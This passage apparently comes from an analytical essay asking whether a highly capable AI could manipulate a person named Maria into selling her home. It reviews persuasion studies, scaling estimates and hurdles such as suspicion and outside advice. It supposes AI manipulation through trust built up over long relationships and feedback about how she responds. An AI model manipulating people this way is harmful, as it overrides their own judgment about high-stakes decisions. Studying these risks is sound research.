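- **She may not engage.** The experiments recruited volunteers and paid them to talk. The 2025 study calls this the critical bottleneck, because it is unclear whether people would keep up long, demanding conversations with an AI outside a survey. If Maria deletes the buyer's messages, it doesn't matter how good they are.
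- **She has time.** A sale takes weeks, and persuasion fades. The buyer has to keep her persuaded until she signs.
- **She can ask other people.** A sister or a lawyer can point out what the buyer left out. Participants in the experiments talked to one partner about one issue, so the results say little about how persuasion holds up against competing advice.
- **The stakes are high.** Somebody who gives away 50 pence after a ten-minute chat may be much more careful with a home. In the GPT-4 debates, the advantage over human opponents was not statistically significant on the topics people felt most strongly about, although the estimate was still large and the groups were small.
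- **She may become suspicious.** One clumsy attempt could end the contact, and feedback is useless once the manipulator can neither observe her nor reach her.

A buyer with a 90% chance of getting past each of these five hurdles would get past all of them only 59% of the time.

The evidence for some of these hurdles is weaker than it seems. Participants recognized GPT-4 as an AI in about three out of four debates, yet people who thought they were debating an AI moved toward its position more than those who thought they were debating a person. Nobody knows whether the belief caused the shift or the shift caused the belief. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Still, noticing that a partner is an AI is different from noticing that it is trying to get your home.

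Distrust also doesn't reliably predict what people will do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changes to an AI's emotional language and apparent personality affected how much people trusted it, but did not consistently affect what they gave to charity. This suggests that a manipulator could fail to get Maria's signature after winning her trust, or get it despite losing some of that trust.

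Strong beliefs can change too. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion and deception, describes a study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a language model had large and lasting effects on conspiracy beliefs that people considered important. The study did not compare the model with human persuaders. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, later work found that AI can also persuade people to adopt such beliefs. People have less at stake in changing a belief than in selling a home, so these findings weaken the argument from high stakes but do not refute it.

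The experiments may also have tested the wrong kind of relationship. Their participants talked to strangers, usually for about 15 minutes. A system that had talked with Maria every day for two years would have had hundreds of chances to see how she responds, giving it both the feedback and the data for better predictions. She might also have come to seek its advice. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that nobody has tested whether repeated conversations with an AI sustain or compound its effects.

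A superintelligence might also be far more persuasive than any system so far. The 2025 study estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move opinions by about 1.6 points more, and one trained with a hundred times as much by about 3.2 points more. This trend doesn't suggest a sudden jump to control over individuals, but it is based on similar models and may not hold for a very different system. The study also estimated that combining its most effective methods would shift opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

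Even perfect prediction wouldn't guarantee control. Suppose a predictor could work out exactly how Maria would respond to every offer, argument and lie available to the buyer. The predictor could then identify any that would get her to sell, but it's possible that none would.
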